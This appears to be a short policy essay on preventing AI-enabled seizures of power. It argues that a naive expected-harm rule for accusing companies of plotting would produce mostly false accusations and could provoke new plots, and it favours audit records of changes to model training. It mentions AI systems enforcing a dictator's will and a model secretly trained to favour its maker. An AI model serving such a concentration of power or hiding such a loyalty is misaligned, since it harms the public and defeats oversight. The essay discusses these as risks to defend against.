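A false accusation can ruin an innocent person's career, and it may lead a government to take control of a company that has done nothing wrong. But missing a real plan to seize power could be far worse, because people might never be able to undo the result. If machines did all the work and fighting, strikes and uprisings would achieve nothing. AI systems could also keep enforcing a dictator's wishes after his death.

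As a crude rule, we should accuse someone when the chance that they have a plan, multiplied by the harm of missing it, exceeds the chance that they don't, multiplied by the harm of a false accusation. If missing a plan is 99 times as bad as accusing an innocent person, this rule means accusing anyone who is more than 1% likely to be plotting.

That can't be a good rule. Suppose there are 100 companies, and each has a 2% chance of plotting. Under the rule, we would accuse all of them, and on average about 98 of the accusations would be false. The calculation also treats the number of plots as fixed, but accusations could increase it. 80,000 Hours warns that if everyone thinks that everyone else is trying to consolidate power, people may try to seize it first. If each false accusation had a 2% chance of starting a new plot, the 98 false accusations would start about two, as many as the true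 accusations exposed. The false accusations would also make it hard to persuade anyone that the two real plots existed.

The great harm that could follow from missing a planned takeover is a better argument for precautions that don't require accusing anyone than for assuming intent. A government could, for example, require every developer of advanced AI to keep a secure record of who changed a model's training and why. An honest company needs most of that record anyway to find its own mistakes. If a model later turned out to favour its maker, investigators could use the record to check whether someone had trained it to do so.
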